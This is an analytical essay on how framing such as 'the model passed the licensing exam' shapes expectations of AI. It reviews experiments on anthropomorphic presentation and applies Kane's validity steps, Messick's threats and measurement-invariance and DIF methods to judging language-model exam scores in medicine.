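A licensing exam covers a small part of a doctor's work, so a reader who hears that a model passed has to guess how it would do on the rest. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied such guesses using trivia questions. In the study, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and their partner's. The partner was either another person or an AI system, and the researchers matched the human and AI partners to be about equally accurate on each topic.

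Participants who never saw their partner's real scores expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and a human partner by 0.8. Other participants saw the real scores after every set, but even after 16 sets they rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than human partners who did equally well.

They also expected an AI partner's scores on different topics to be more closely linked than a person's. When a weak AI partner did worse overall than they had expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. This suggests that people attribute a single general ability to AI systems more than they do to other people.

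This is partial evidence against the idea that people simply apply their picture of a person to a machine. Participants also relied less on their view of their own abilities when judging an AI partner than when judging a human one. If that holds for medicine, describing a model as a doctor could even narrow what readers expect of it, since people know that a good doctor may be a poor lawyer. None of these studies tested this.

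Projection was stronger where questions had no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices, for example between a safe payment and a risky one, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's actual choice. People's predictions about GPT-4o also followed their own preferences, about as closely as predictions about other people did. The results may differ from those of the trivia study because most people believe computers are good at facts but have no comparable belief about what a computer would do with a gamble.

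Wrong guesses about what else a model can do can make a better model more harmful in use. Vafa and his colleagues give the example of a model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who tries the second model may conclude that it can do all of mathematics and give it single-variable problems too. It then makes more errors than the first model, which the user trusted only with arithmetic.

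To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models from 0 to 1 on how well their answers matched people's likely expectations. For a user willing to rely on any answer with a better than even chance of being right, GPT-4 matched best, at 0.569. For a user who insists on 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, but the best model reached only 0.392, so the reversal is tiny. The models are also old, and the expectations came from the researchers' program, not directly from people. The study gives good reason to think such mismatches can happen, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how large they are for a current model.

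### Experiments that changed the description

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment in which they varied how an AI system looked and sounded. People solved 78% of the easy maths problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI's success rate was 66% on both. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

Participants made 60 practice decisions, each time choosing a person or the AI to solve a problem and then seeing whether the answer was right. At the end, they decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. For half the participants, the AI was called "Morgan", had a human-like logo and displayed its answers as if someone were typing them. The researchers described its behaviour in the active voice. For the other half, the AI was a "black box", which the researchers described in the passive voice and without any reference to a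 human being.

| | "Morgan" (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI for both kinds of problem (over-adoption) | 34% | 15% |
| Chose the AI for hard problems only (best choice) | 55% | 73% |
| Expected AI success before practice, easy problems | 89% | 75% |
| Expected AI success before practice, hard problems | 79% | 63% |
| Expected AI success after practice, easy problems | 71% | 61% |
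| Expected AI success after practice, hard problems | 70% | 65% |

Projection can explain the over-adoption. Someone who sees the AI beat people on hard problems concludes that it is more able than people and expects it to beat them on easy problems too. The researchers show that under full projection, using the AI for only one kind of problem is never a stable choice, even when it is the best one. Participants' expectations for the two kinds of problem were also more closely correlated with Morgan than with the black box, which fits this explanation.

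The AI's true success rate was 66%. The lower half of the table shows that, after practice, the Morgan group overestimated it on easy problems by about 5 points and the black-box group underestimated it by about 5. The black-box group's estimates were therefore no more accurate, but their error happened to favour the right choice. If the AI had been slightly better than people on easy problems, the same caution could have led to the wrong choice. The difference in over-adoption remained after adjustment for participants' initial expectations, so general optimism about Morgan is probably not the whole explanation.

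Over-adoption would also lower scores only a fairly small amount here. Using the AI for all 20 final problems would give 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for never using it.

The over-adoption figures come from small groups, about 20 people in one and 9 in the other. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less over-adoption with the black box, which makes that result more credible, but it showed no increase in best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labelled the problems as "grade school" or "high school" level and collected the second sample, in which the increase appeared. The increase in best choices needs another replication.

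It is also unclear which change mattered, because the name, logo, typing effect and wording all differed at once. The label "black box" is hardly neutral and may have lowered expectations as much as Morgan raised them, and there was no third group with a plain description for comparison. The maths answers came from the same 2023 version of ChatGPT, but its age matters less here because the researchers set the success rates by choosing the problems.

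The most direct test of wording alone found little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 815 people in the United States answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems (programs that suggest what to watch or buy), with or without human-like wording. For each topic, the researchers changed only the wording. In one version, participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". In the other, the phrase was "the mechanisms behind them".

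The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether safety tests work, and whether AI will match or replace doctors and teachers. They reported the results as Bayes factors, where a factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the data were five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it made one. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, views on whether AI would become as good as teachers. People who read about language models in human-like terms also didn't use such terms more in their own writing, with a Bayes factor of about 18 in favour of no difference.

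A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Their views of AI's effect on society became much more negative (the Bayes factor in favour of a change was more than 147,000), and their confidence in safety testing fell. The survey could therefore detect a change of opinion within one session, at least on some questions.

The evidence that wording has no effect is weaker on the questions closest to medicine. The catastrophe articles read by the fifth group didn't shift the combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers (the Bayes factor was 7 in favour of no change), so that group's results can't confirm that the measure would have detected an effect of wording. Among people who read about language models, the evidence was inconclusive for the question of whether AI will be as good as doctors at managing treatment, but it favoured no effect for the question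 of whether they would prefer an AI to a doctor.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports that two earlier experiments also found no overall effect. Inie and colleagues (2024) found that human-like descriptions of AI products did not change people's trust in them. Dorsch and Deroy (2025) found that calling AI for cars "trustworthy" or "reliable" made no overall difference to how people judged it. Both teams suggested that effects might depend on the technology, the wording and the question.

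### Why the results differ

The results for Morgan and the black box don't fit well with one possible explanation, that people have to use an AI system, and not just read about it, before its presentation affects them. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between judging a system from what is visible and judging it from working with it. Before anyone had made a practice decision, the expectations of the Morgan and black-box groups already differed by 14 points on easy problems and 16 on hard ones. After 60 decisions, experience with the AI had narrowed these gaps to 10 and 5 points.

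Length of exposure doesn't explain the disagreement either. The Morgan experiment was designed to take about 15 minutes, and participants in the reading study took 38 on average. The reading study's researchers acknowledge that months of reading that models "understand" and "pass" might still have an effect that one session can't show. He et al. found no clear sign that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices better or projected their own preferences onto it less. But their study didn't vary the wording, so it can't show whether repeated human-like descriptions have a cumulative effect.

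A better explanation is that the experiments measured different kinds of belief. The reading study mostly measured general opinions about AI, which people may have held for years, while Dreyfuss and Raux asked how many problems a particular system would get right. Mao and colleagues found that a change in presentation can affect a narrow belief without affecting a broader one. They showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. Those who saw three thought it could do more kinds of things but did not reliably rate it as more intelligent. The study didn't test human-like wording, so it supports the explanation only by analogy. The null result of Inie and colleagues counts somewhat against the explanation, because trust in a particular product is closer to a forecast of performance than to an opinion about society.

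The strength of the contrast probably matters too. The reading study changed phrases scattered through several pages of otherwise identical text, while Dreyfuss and Raux compared a named assistant with a black box. "The model passed the licensing exam" falls between the two. The sentence is short, but it is often the whole message, and it encourages readers to predict how the model will perform. It could therefore plausibly affect the hospital's two managers, but the existing experiments don't show by how much.

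### The missing experiment

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, not clinicians or researchers, and they judged school maths, trivia, parenting advice, economic choices or AI in general rather than a model's exam score. Clinicians could interpret a score better, because they know how much of their work an exam leaves out, or worse, because they know in detail what a colleague who passed can do and could assume the model can do the same. Medical expertise evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about AI. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists became no more accurate when they had high-quality AI predictions, because they gave those predictions the wrong weight.

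A suitable experiment would give clinicians one of two versions of a one-page account of a real model's results. The first might read: "The model passed the medical licensing exam with 95%, well above the 60% that a candidate needs." The second might read: "The model's output matched the answer key on 95% of a set of licensing-exam questions. The pass mark for candidates is about 60%." Both versions need to include the pass mark. Otherwise, only the group that read "passed" would know that the score was above it, and any difference between the groups could come from that information instead of the framing.

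Each account would also describe one mistake by the model. Following the design of the parenting study, the researchers would prepare pairs of mistakes that other clinicians had rated as equally harmful, one common among doctors and the other almost unheard of. Half the readers of each version would see the common mistake and half would see the rare one.

Participants would then forecast how many cases out of 20 the model would handle correctly on each of several tasks, such as new exam questions, dose calculations and conversations in which it has to ask a patient for missing information. The researchers would have run the model on these tasks beforehand, so they could tell whether each forecast was too high or too low. Without those results, they could see whether the groups' forecasts differed, but not which group was more accurate. Finally, participants would choose which tasks they would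 let the model assist with on a ward.

If the word "passed" leads people to credit the model with untested skills, readers of the first version should give higher forecasts than the other group for the patient conversations but similar ones for new exam questions. If it also strengthens projection, the strange mistake should lower their forecasts more. Both could happen, and the framing would then make clinicians too confident before a strange mistake and too dismissive after it.

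The number of participants needed depends on the effect being tested. If forecasts vary between clinicians with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an experiment with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect would need about 500 clinicians to find a 5-point difference between the two wordings, or about 125 to find a 10-point difference. The initial gap between Morgan and the black box was 14 to 16 points, but that came from a much stronger contrast. Testing whether the wording changes the reaction to a strange mistake by 5 points would take about 2,000 clinicians, because the test compares two differences, each with its own error.

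A version for researchers could test whether framing influences which tests they choose. They would read one of the two accounts, then divide 100 hours of testing among further exams, simulated patients and checks on simple tasks that doctors never fail. If readers of the "passed" version gave more of their hours to exams, that would be direct evidence for Shapira's suggestion that people trust human tests because they tend to anthropomorphise.

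## Stating what an exam score is supposed to prove

Whether readers expect too much or too little of a model depends on what its exam score supports. To find out what the score supports, a hospital manager has to write down the conclusion she wants to draw, such as "the model can safely answer patients' questions about their medicines", and every assumption she needs to draw it from the score.

People who design tests for doctors and nurses have a standard way of listing such assumptions. It comes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who divided the argument from a test to a decision into four steps. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains the method for teachers.

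### Kane's four steps

1. Scoring: the recorded mark reflects what the test-taker did.
2. Generalisation: the mark reflects how the test-taker would do across everything the exam could have asked.
3. Extrapolation: doing well on the exam goes with doing well in real life.
4. Decision: the result is a sound basis for the action someone wants to take.

Strong evidence for one step can't make up for missing evidence for another. The table shows the steps for a person who wants a medical licence and for a model that a hospital wants to use to answer patients' questions about medicines.

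| Step | Person seeking a licence | Model answering patients' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The examiners compare the answers with an official key. | A program picks out the chosen option from the model's text. The tester has to check that it does so correctly and that the model received the whole question. |
| Generalisation | Every version of the exam follows the same content plan, and the examiners adjust scores between versions. | The tester has to repeat questions, reword them and add new ones, because the model's answers may change. |
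| Extrapolation | Doctors with higher scores have slightly lower patient mortality, and every candidate has also worked under supervision. | Someone has to compare models' exam scores with their answers to real patients. |
| Decision | The score is one of several conditions for a licence. | The hospital has to show that patients do better with the model than with what they would use otherwise. |

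Evidence that an exam score is valid for people can't simply be applied to a language model. Cook and Hatala write that, strictly speaking, validity evidence applies only to the purpose, setting and group of learners for which it was collected. In practice, testers do borrow evidence from similar cases, but they have to ask how the new case differs. Even for people, the evidence has to be kept up to date. According to NBME's *2025–2026 annual transparency report*, the makers of the USMLE began a review in late 2025 of whether the exam still matches what doctors do, starting with a panel of experts and moving on to a survey of practising physicians.

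Few researchers who test models write out these steps, but García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) did so for their own results in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*. They gave the January 2026 Spanish entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy to six versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude, each with two prompts. The best combination of model and prompt answered 795 of 839 questions correctly (94.8%). The researchers considered the scoring step supported. They limited the generalisation step to these questions and models because they had run each combination only once. They described clinical competence as untested and said that the study did not validate any clinical decision.

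How much evidence the later steps need depends on the use. Cook and Hatala compare exams with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening healthy men, because it often gives false alarms and leads to needless biopsies, but it remains useful for monitoring patients after prostate cancer treatment. An exam score can likewise be good evidence for one use of a model and poor evidence for another. If a medical school wants a model to explain past exam questions to students, the task is very close to the test, and a high score provides most of the evidence the school needs. The school would still have to check the explanations, since a model can give a bad reason for a correct answer. If a hospital wants the same model to advise patients, most of the evidence it needs has to come from elsewhere.

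Writing the argument out also shows what to test next. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's method, advises collecting evidence for the most doubtful assumption. For a model that already scores above 90% on several licensing exams, that assumption is usually extrapolation, and another licensing exam would only strengthen the part of the argument that is already strongest.

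### Tests that measure too little and scores that measure something else

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two general ways a score can mislead. A test may capture too little of what it is meant to measure, which he called construct underrepresentation. Or something unrelated to what the test is meant to measure may raise or lower scores, which he called construct-irrelevant variance.

Licensing exams underrepresent the construct if the construct is everything a hospital wants from a model. The computer scientist Deborah Raji and her colleagues Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer made this case in the journal *NEJM AI*. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* summarises their argument that exam questions leave out the complexity of real cases, can't be adapted to different kinds of clinical work, and draw on the knowledge of physicians but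 not of nurses and other staff. The article also cites a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data, and very few tested whether a model could write a prescription, summarise a conversation or talk to a patient.

Raji and her colleagues want researchers to start with clinical work instead, by asking clinicians what they do all day, recording what people type into a model during a pilot, and using hospitals' records of how staff use the tools they already have. Raji told Science News that multiple-choice questions are "not indicative" of real doctors' performance either. That goes a little too far, because there is a small but measurable link between USMLE scores and patient deaths. Her main point, that a test without conversations gives no information about conversations, doesn't depend on that claim. Tests can miss strengths as easily as weaknesses,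 so a model with a mediocre exam score might be excellent at summarising notes.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues' study gives a good example of an irrelevant influence. Thirty-four of the nursing and pharmacy questions came with an image, but the researchers' script sent the models only the text. The odds of a correct answer on these questions were about a ninth of the odds on questions without images. On the medical exam, where the researchers supplied the images by hand, the odds on image questions were about a third of those on the others. The exams differ in other ways too, so the missing images may not explain the whole gap. Still, no examiner would treat a nurse's mistakes as ignorance of nursing if the images were missing from her exam. The researchers analysed these questions separately, since reporting only the total would have underrated the models.

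Irrelevant influences can also raise a score, as when a model has seen the questions in training.

### The "ontological error" argument

Messick's two threats are faults that a better test might fix. Sühr and colleagues make a more basic objection. They imagine strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. Similarly, they argue, an intelligence test or a personality questionnaire will always produce a score for a language model, whether or not the model has the trait that the test measures in people. Treating that score as a measurement of the human trait, without first showing that the test works on models, is in their view an "ontological error", meaning a mistake about what kind of thing exists.

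Psychologists build a test by starting with a theory of some trait in people and writing questions that ought to reflect it. Then they give the questions to a sample of the people they want to measure, and keep the questions whose answers vary together as the theory predicts. The meaning of a score depends on those patterns in human answers. A model doesn't come from the population they sampled, so the patterns may not hold for it. The trait itself may not apply to a model either, because the theory describes people, who have bodies and social lives.

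A personality test score can easily look human for the wrong reason. Many questionnaires use a scale from 1 to 5 and include reversed questions, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I tend to be quiet" lowers it. A program that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on each ordinary question and 6 − 4 = 2 on each reversed one, for an average of 3 if there are equal numbers of each. In one human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, average scores on the five main traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66, so the program would look like an ordinary person even though it had ignored every question. Sühr and colleagues report that some chatbots answer roughly this way.

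A licensing exam is harder to pass without reading the questions than a personality test, since a program that always chose the second of four options would score about 25%. The heart-rate analogy is also stronger than the argument it illustrates, because a robot arm clearly has no pulse, but Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a language model has no personality. They formally claim that interpreting a model's score as we would a person's requires evidence that is currently missing. Researchers could look for it by, for example, checking whether the questions work the same way for models and people.

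The argument is also weaker for some constructs than for others. Anxiety may require an inner life, but a hospital can define "gives the correct dose" entirely by the output. For constructs like that, a better comparison might be a medical thermometer used on a dog. The thermometer gives the right temperature, but it would be a mistake to apply the human chart, because 38.5°C is a fever in a person and normal in a dog. Similarly, an exam might measure how much medical knowledge a model's answers contain, even though its pass mark is a standard for people.

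Sühr and colleagues mostly worry that people will overrate models, but the robot that reads 0 is an equally good warning against underrating them.

### Using exams only to rank models

One reply is that benchmarks don't have to measure any trait, human or otherwise. According to Sühr and colleagues, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning because they let researchers rank models. Anyone can try any method, and it counts as an improvement if it raises the score. For this purpose, a licensing exam is a convenient list of hard questions, and it doesn't matter that the examiners wrote them for people.

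There is good evidence that programs can keep the same ranking on a test even when their scores change. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original methods. The programs' accuracy changed a good deal on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Other researchers have since found stable rankings under many conditions.

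Sühr and colleagues accept this, but they argue that the scores themselves remain unreliable and that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data. They also cite cases in which results on the old and new test sets were uncorrelated or even negatively correlated.

Hardt's reply therefore supports claims such as "this model answers licensing questions better than last year's version". It doesn't support "the model passed", which compares a score with a standard for people. It also doesn't support the general claim that "the model beats doctors", because doctors and models learned in entirely different ways and their order on one task may not hold on the next. And it doesn't show that any of the ranked models is good enough for a hospital to use.

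Even a ranking can mislead a hospital choosing between products, because an overall average depends on how many questions each subject has. MMLU, the large multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A new model that did 10 percentage points better in law and 30 points worse in chemistry would gain about 176 correct answers and lose about 91, so it would rank higher, even though a pharmacist would want the old model. Near-perfect scores also make models hard to rank. On the Spanish exams, all twelve combinations of model and prompt answered the same 668 of 828 questions correctly, which left only 160 to tell them apart.

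General models and products made for doctors have ranked differently in different tests. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) describes a study from NYU Langone Health, published in June 2026, in which general models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did better than two medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's Expert AI. Weeks later, another team reported that physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of three general models. OpenEvidence had supplied the questions for the second study, which came from its own users and were much longer than the ones NYU doctors had asked. The second study's lead author, Jean Feng, said the choice of questions and the grading method might be one reason the results conflicted. A hospital that wants to rank these products should use a test with questions like its own.

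### How often benchmark authors make the argument

Hardt's reply applies to authors who claim only that their benchmark ranks models. Most authors claim more. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well they support those claims. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and found 445 articles that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the articles, using the same set of questions for each.

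| What the article did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence or argument that it measured this | 53.4% |
| Compared results with people's | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or gave margins of error | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the articles had a definition that most experts would accept. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' needs better than earlier ones. Kane's extrapolation step is the weakest, since more than two-thirds of the articles made no comparison with a more realistic setting.

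The reviewers' judgements were sometimes debatable. Two reviewers reading the same article had an agreement of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most articles had only one main reviewer. The review also excluded medical journals, where many of the exam studies appear. The review is still solid evidence of a widespread habit in computer science, and the exact percentages matter less.

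Some of the faults that Bean and colleagues describe come directly from borrowing a human exam. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that benchmarks often reuse, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well the model calculates with awkward numbers. Exam writers also have no reason to ask the same question in five wordings, because a person who understood the first would understand the rest, but doing so would be a useful test of a model.

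### Convenience or anthropomorphism

Researchers keep using human exams even though the argument for them is often missing. Shapira attributed this to anthropomorphism, but convenience is a simpler explanation. Raji calls medical exams the "lowest hanging fruit". They are the most available medical tests, and a researcher can download one and run it the same day.

The NYU study illustrates the difference in effort. It used 500 multiple-choice questions, 500 conversations from an OpenAI benchmark, and 100 real questions from doctors at NYU. The first two sets already existed, and the researchers could have software grade the answers. For the third, Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that three physicians had to judge every answer without knowing which system had produced it. The researchers added this set only after the journal's reviewers had criticised the other two.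 Two outside experts Spichak interviewed found it the most convincing part of the study.

Bean and colleagues' figures also suggest that researchers tend to use what is easily available. For 39% of the benchmarks, researchers chose at least some questions because they were easy to get. About 43% reused material from earlier benchmarks, slightly more than the 38% that used "human exams and other pre-existing sources". (The review doesn't count human exams separately.) And 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, which takes almost no effort.

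A weak justification doesn't show that researchers have confused models with people. Cook and Hatala cite a 2013 review of more than 400 studies of simulation-based tests for health professionals, which found serious and frequent gaps in the evidence for those tests too. People took those tests, so anthropomorphism can't have caused the gaps.

Convenience is therefore the better-supported explanation for why researchers choose a test, but it doesn't explain their conclusions. An exam being free to download is no reason to write that the model performs at the level of a trainee. Framing could strongly influence how researchers describe the results even if it has little influence on which test they run.

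Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

- Someone could publish a set of real clinical questions with an answer key, in the same file format as a popular exam benchmark. If convenience is the reason for using exams, many teams should take up the new set. If teams keep choosing the exam when both are equally easy, they must value something else about it. That might still be the chance to compare with older results, so the cleanest version would use an exam that nobody has yet given to a model.
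- Researchers sometimes go to a lot of trouble to use a human exam, for example by recruiting students to sit the same paper. Interviews or early drafts could show whether they did so because they needed a comparison group or because they thought of the model as a candidate.
- Reviewers could compare papers that used equally cheap tests, some written for people and some for machines, and in which models scored about the same. If authors draw broader conclusions from the human exams, convenience can't be the reason.

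### Whether a poor score would have counted

In August 2025 OpenEvidence (2025) announced the first AI to score 100% on the USMLE. Since the real exam papers are secret, a careful reader would start with Kane's scoring step and ask which questions the company used. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, was modest about the last two steps. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reports that he agreed the score was not the best way to evaluate the product in a clinical context and said it applied strictly to helping future doctors prepare for the exam. But people widely shared the result as evidence of the platform's ability, according to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*. Kucharski asks whether, if the tool had done badly, people would have seen a weakness to fix or dismissed the exam as unlike real medicine.

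The question matters because a test can't count in only one direction. Suppose a manager gives a model an even chance of being good enough for her hospital. She thinks it 80% likely that the model will score above 90%, and such a score would raise her confidence from 50% to 60%. Her confidence before the test has to equal the average of what it might be afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. If x is her confidence after a low score, then

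0.50 = 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × x

which gives x = 0.10. A low score should almost convince her that the model isn't good enough. If she would shrug off a low score and stay at 50%, the same equation says that a high score should leave her at 50% too.

The NYU study came close to testing Kucharski's question. Its 500 multiple-choice questions came from MedQA, the public set of USMLE-style questions, and OpenEvidence did worse on them than the general models. The company objected that those models had seen the questions and answers in training, and asked the journal to retract the paper. Nadler told Palmer he would let researchers run automated tests on the product only under certain conditions, one of which was that they use no multiple-choice benchmarks. Yet in 2023 OpenEvidence had advertised that its system made 77% fewer errors on the USMLE than ChatGPT, and in 2025 Nadler told Fierce Healthcare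 that his product had scored 100% and GPT-5 97%.

The company's objection may still be right. Contamination is a real problem, and if the rival models had memorised the answers, their lead on MedQA means little. But the same worry applies to any high score on public questions, including the company's own. Contamination also can't explain why the general models did better on the 100 questions from NYU doctors, which were not public. OpenEvidence criticised those questions on other grounds, such as how the researchers had selected them. The comparison with 2025 isn't perfect, because OpenEvidence scored below its rivals rather than failing an exam. It is also only one company, with a great deal of money at stake.

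Makers of general models also look for faults in the test after a bad result, and sometimes they find real ones. Kucharski describes a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. OpenAI replied that the researchers had made the model choose an option after a single message, without letting it ask questions. When the company repeated the test and allowed questions, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the apparently worrying cases. Researchers at Macquarie University made a similar argument. So the original study probably did underrate the model. But a company with a flattering result has little reason to look for such faults.

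Physicians learn not to order a test if the result won't change how they treat the patient. A hospital can apply the same rule by writing down, before anyone runs the exam, which scores would lead it to try the model or reject it, and which faults in the test would invalidate any result, good or bad.

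## Checking whether exam questions work the same way for models and people

Two test-takers can get the same total by answering different questions correctly. Suppose half the questions on an exam are easy for people and half are hard. People answer 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones correctly, for a total of 70%. A model also scores 70%, but it answers 50% of the easy questions and 90% of the hard ones correctly. If both answered at the same rates on an exam with a different mix of easy and hard questions, their totals would differ.

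| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 50% |
| Hard questions | 50% | 90% |
| First exam (half easy, half hard) | 70% | 70% |
| Next exam, if 80% of it is easy | 82% | 58% |
| Next exam, if 80% of it is hard | 58% | 82% |

A tester who knew only the first totals would expect the model to score as well as people. She would overestimate its score by 24 points on the mostly easy exam and underestimate it by 24 points on the mostly hard one.

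The Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty, can't describe both people and the language model. A 90% chance means that ability exceeds difficulty by 2.2, and a 50% chance means that they are equal, so people's results imply that the hard questions are 2.2 more difficult than the easy ones. No single ability then fits the language model, because its results correspond to an ability 2.2 below people's on the easy questions and 2.2 above on the hard ones.

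### What measurement invariance requires

The formal definition of measurement invariance comes from the psychologist William Meredith. Write X for the answers to a test, w for a test-taker's level of the construct and g for the group the test-taker belongs to. The test is measurement invariant if

F(x | w, g) = F(x | w) for every x, w and g

where F is the probability that X is at most x. Once we know a test-taker's level of the construct, learning which group they belong to should not change what answers we expect. The definition doesn't require the groups to do equally well. Cardiologists may outscore dermatologists on a heart exam without any failure of invariance, provided that a cardiologist and a dermatologist who know equally much about hearts have the same chance on each question.

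Researchers usually check this with an equation for each question. Sühr and colleagues give the simplest, linear version:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + noise

The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the construct. The intercept is the answer expected from someone at zero on the construct's scale, and the noise is everything else that affects the answer. Researchers estimate these quantities separately for each group and compare them in stages. If only the loadings match, they call the result metric invariance. If the intercepts also match, they call it scalar invariance, which a tester needs before comparing the groups' average scores. The strictest stage also requires the same amount of noise in each group.

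Suppose a question on a nursing exam includes a photograph of a wound, and one group of candidates receives the exam without it. At every level of knowledge, these candidates will do worse on that question than those who see the photograph. The question's intercept is lower for them, so comparing the two groups' total scores would be unfair.

For right-or-wrong questions, researchers use a curve like the Rasch formula instead of a straight line. Difficulty serves as the intercept. A more flexible version multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a second number, called discrimination, which serves as the loading.

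### Testing one question at a time

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Test developers normally use DIF analysis to find questions that are unfair to groups such as second-language speakers. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used it to compare students with chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*.

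They used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken, and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam with over 4,800 test-takers. They gave each test 20 times to each of six chatbots, an older and a newer one from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. To match students and chatbots on ability, they used each test-taker's score on all the other questions. Then they fitted this equation to each question:

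log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × (score on the other questions) + b₂ × group + b₃ × (score on the other questions × group)

Group is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the question works the same way for both. If b₂ is not zero, one group has an advantage at a given score, and b₃ shows whether that advantage changes with the score.

The regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. Some of the chemistry differences are very large.

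| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 7 | 97% | 67% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | 37% | 80% |
| Average of all 22 | 71% | 76% |

Much as in the invented example, the averages are similar, but the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' results across the 22 questions is about −0.07, so knowing which questions students found hard would not have helped predict the chatbots' mistakes. Pooling older and newer chatbots may exaggerate the mismatch, since a score near 50% on a question could mean that some chatbots nearly always got it right and others nearly always got it wrong.

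DIF analysis has two weaknesses here. It can only find questions that are unusual compared with the rest of the test, so if every question favoured chatbots equally, the advantage would look like higher ability. And if many questions differ between the groups, the score on the other questions is a poor way to match them. An older method, which compares the groups within bands of similar scores, flagged 17 of the chemistry questions and 29 of the entrance exam questions, so many that it is hard to say which questions are normal. Zeinfeld and colleagues also ran both methods 50 times with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots, to see how often each would flag a question when there was no real difference.

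Flagging a question as working differently for models and people doesn't explain the difference. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a 21-question physics test, and on one question the model chose a wrong answer in 97% of runs. Of 267 first-year physics students, 87% got that question right. The researchers traced the failure to the wording of the English translation, so treating it as a gap in the model's knowledge of physics would have underrated the model.

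### A personality test that works differently for models

The best-known failure of invariance involves personality questionnaires. A program that gives every statement the same answer can look like an average person, because some statements are scored in reverse, which moves its score toward the middle of the usual 1-to-5 scale.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) measured this habit of agreeing regardless of content. They flipped the scores on reversed statements, then subtracted the average of those scores from the average on ordinary statements. Someone who answers consistently gets a result near 0. A program that always answers 4 on a 1-to-5 scale gets 4 − 2 = 2, so the measure detects the habit even though the program's overall average looks normal.

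On a 50-statement questionnaire, the models agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. About a million people who had taken it online averaged close to zero, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, far outside the usual human range. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

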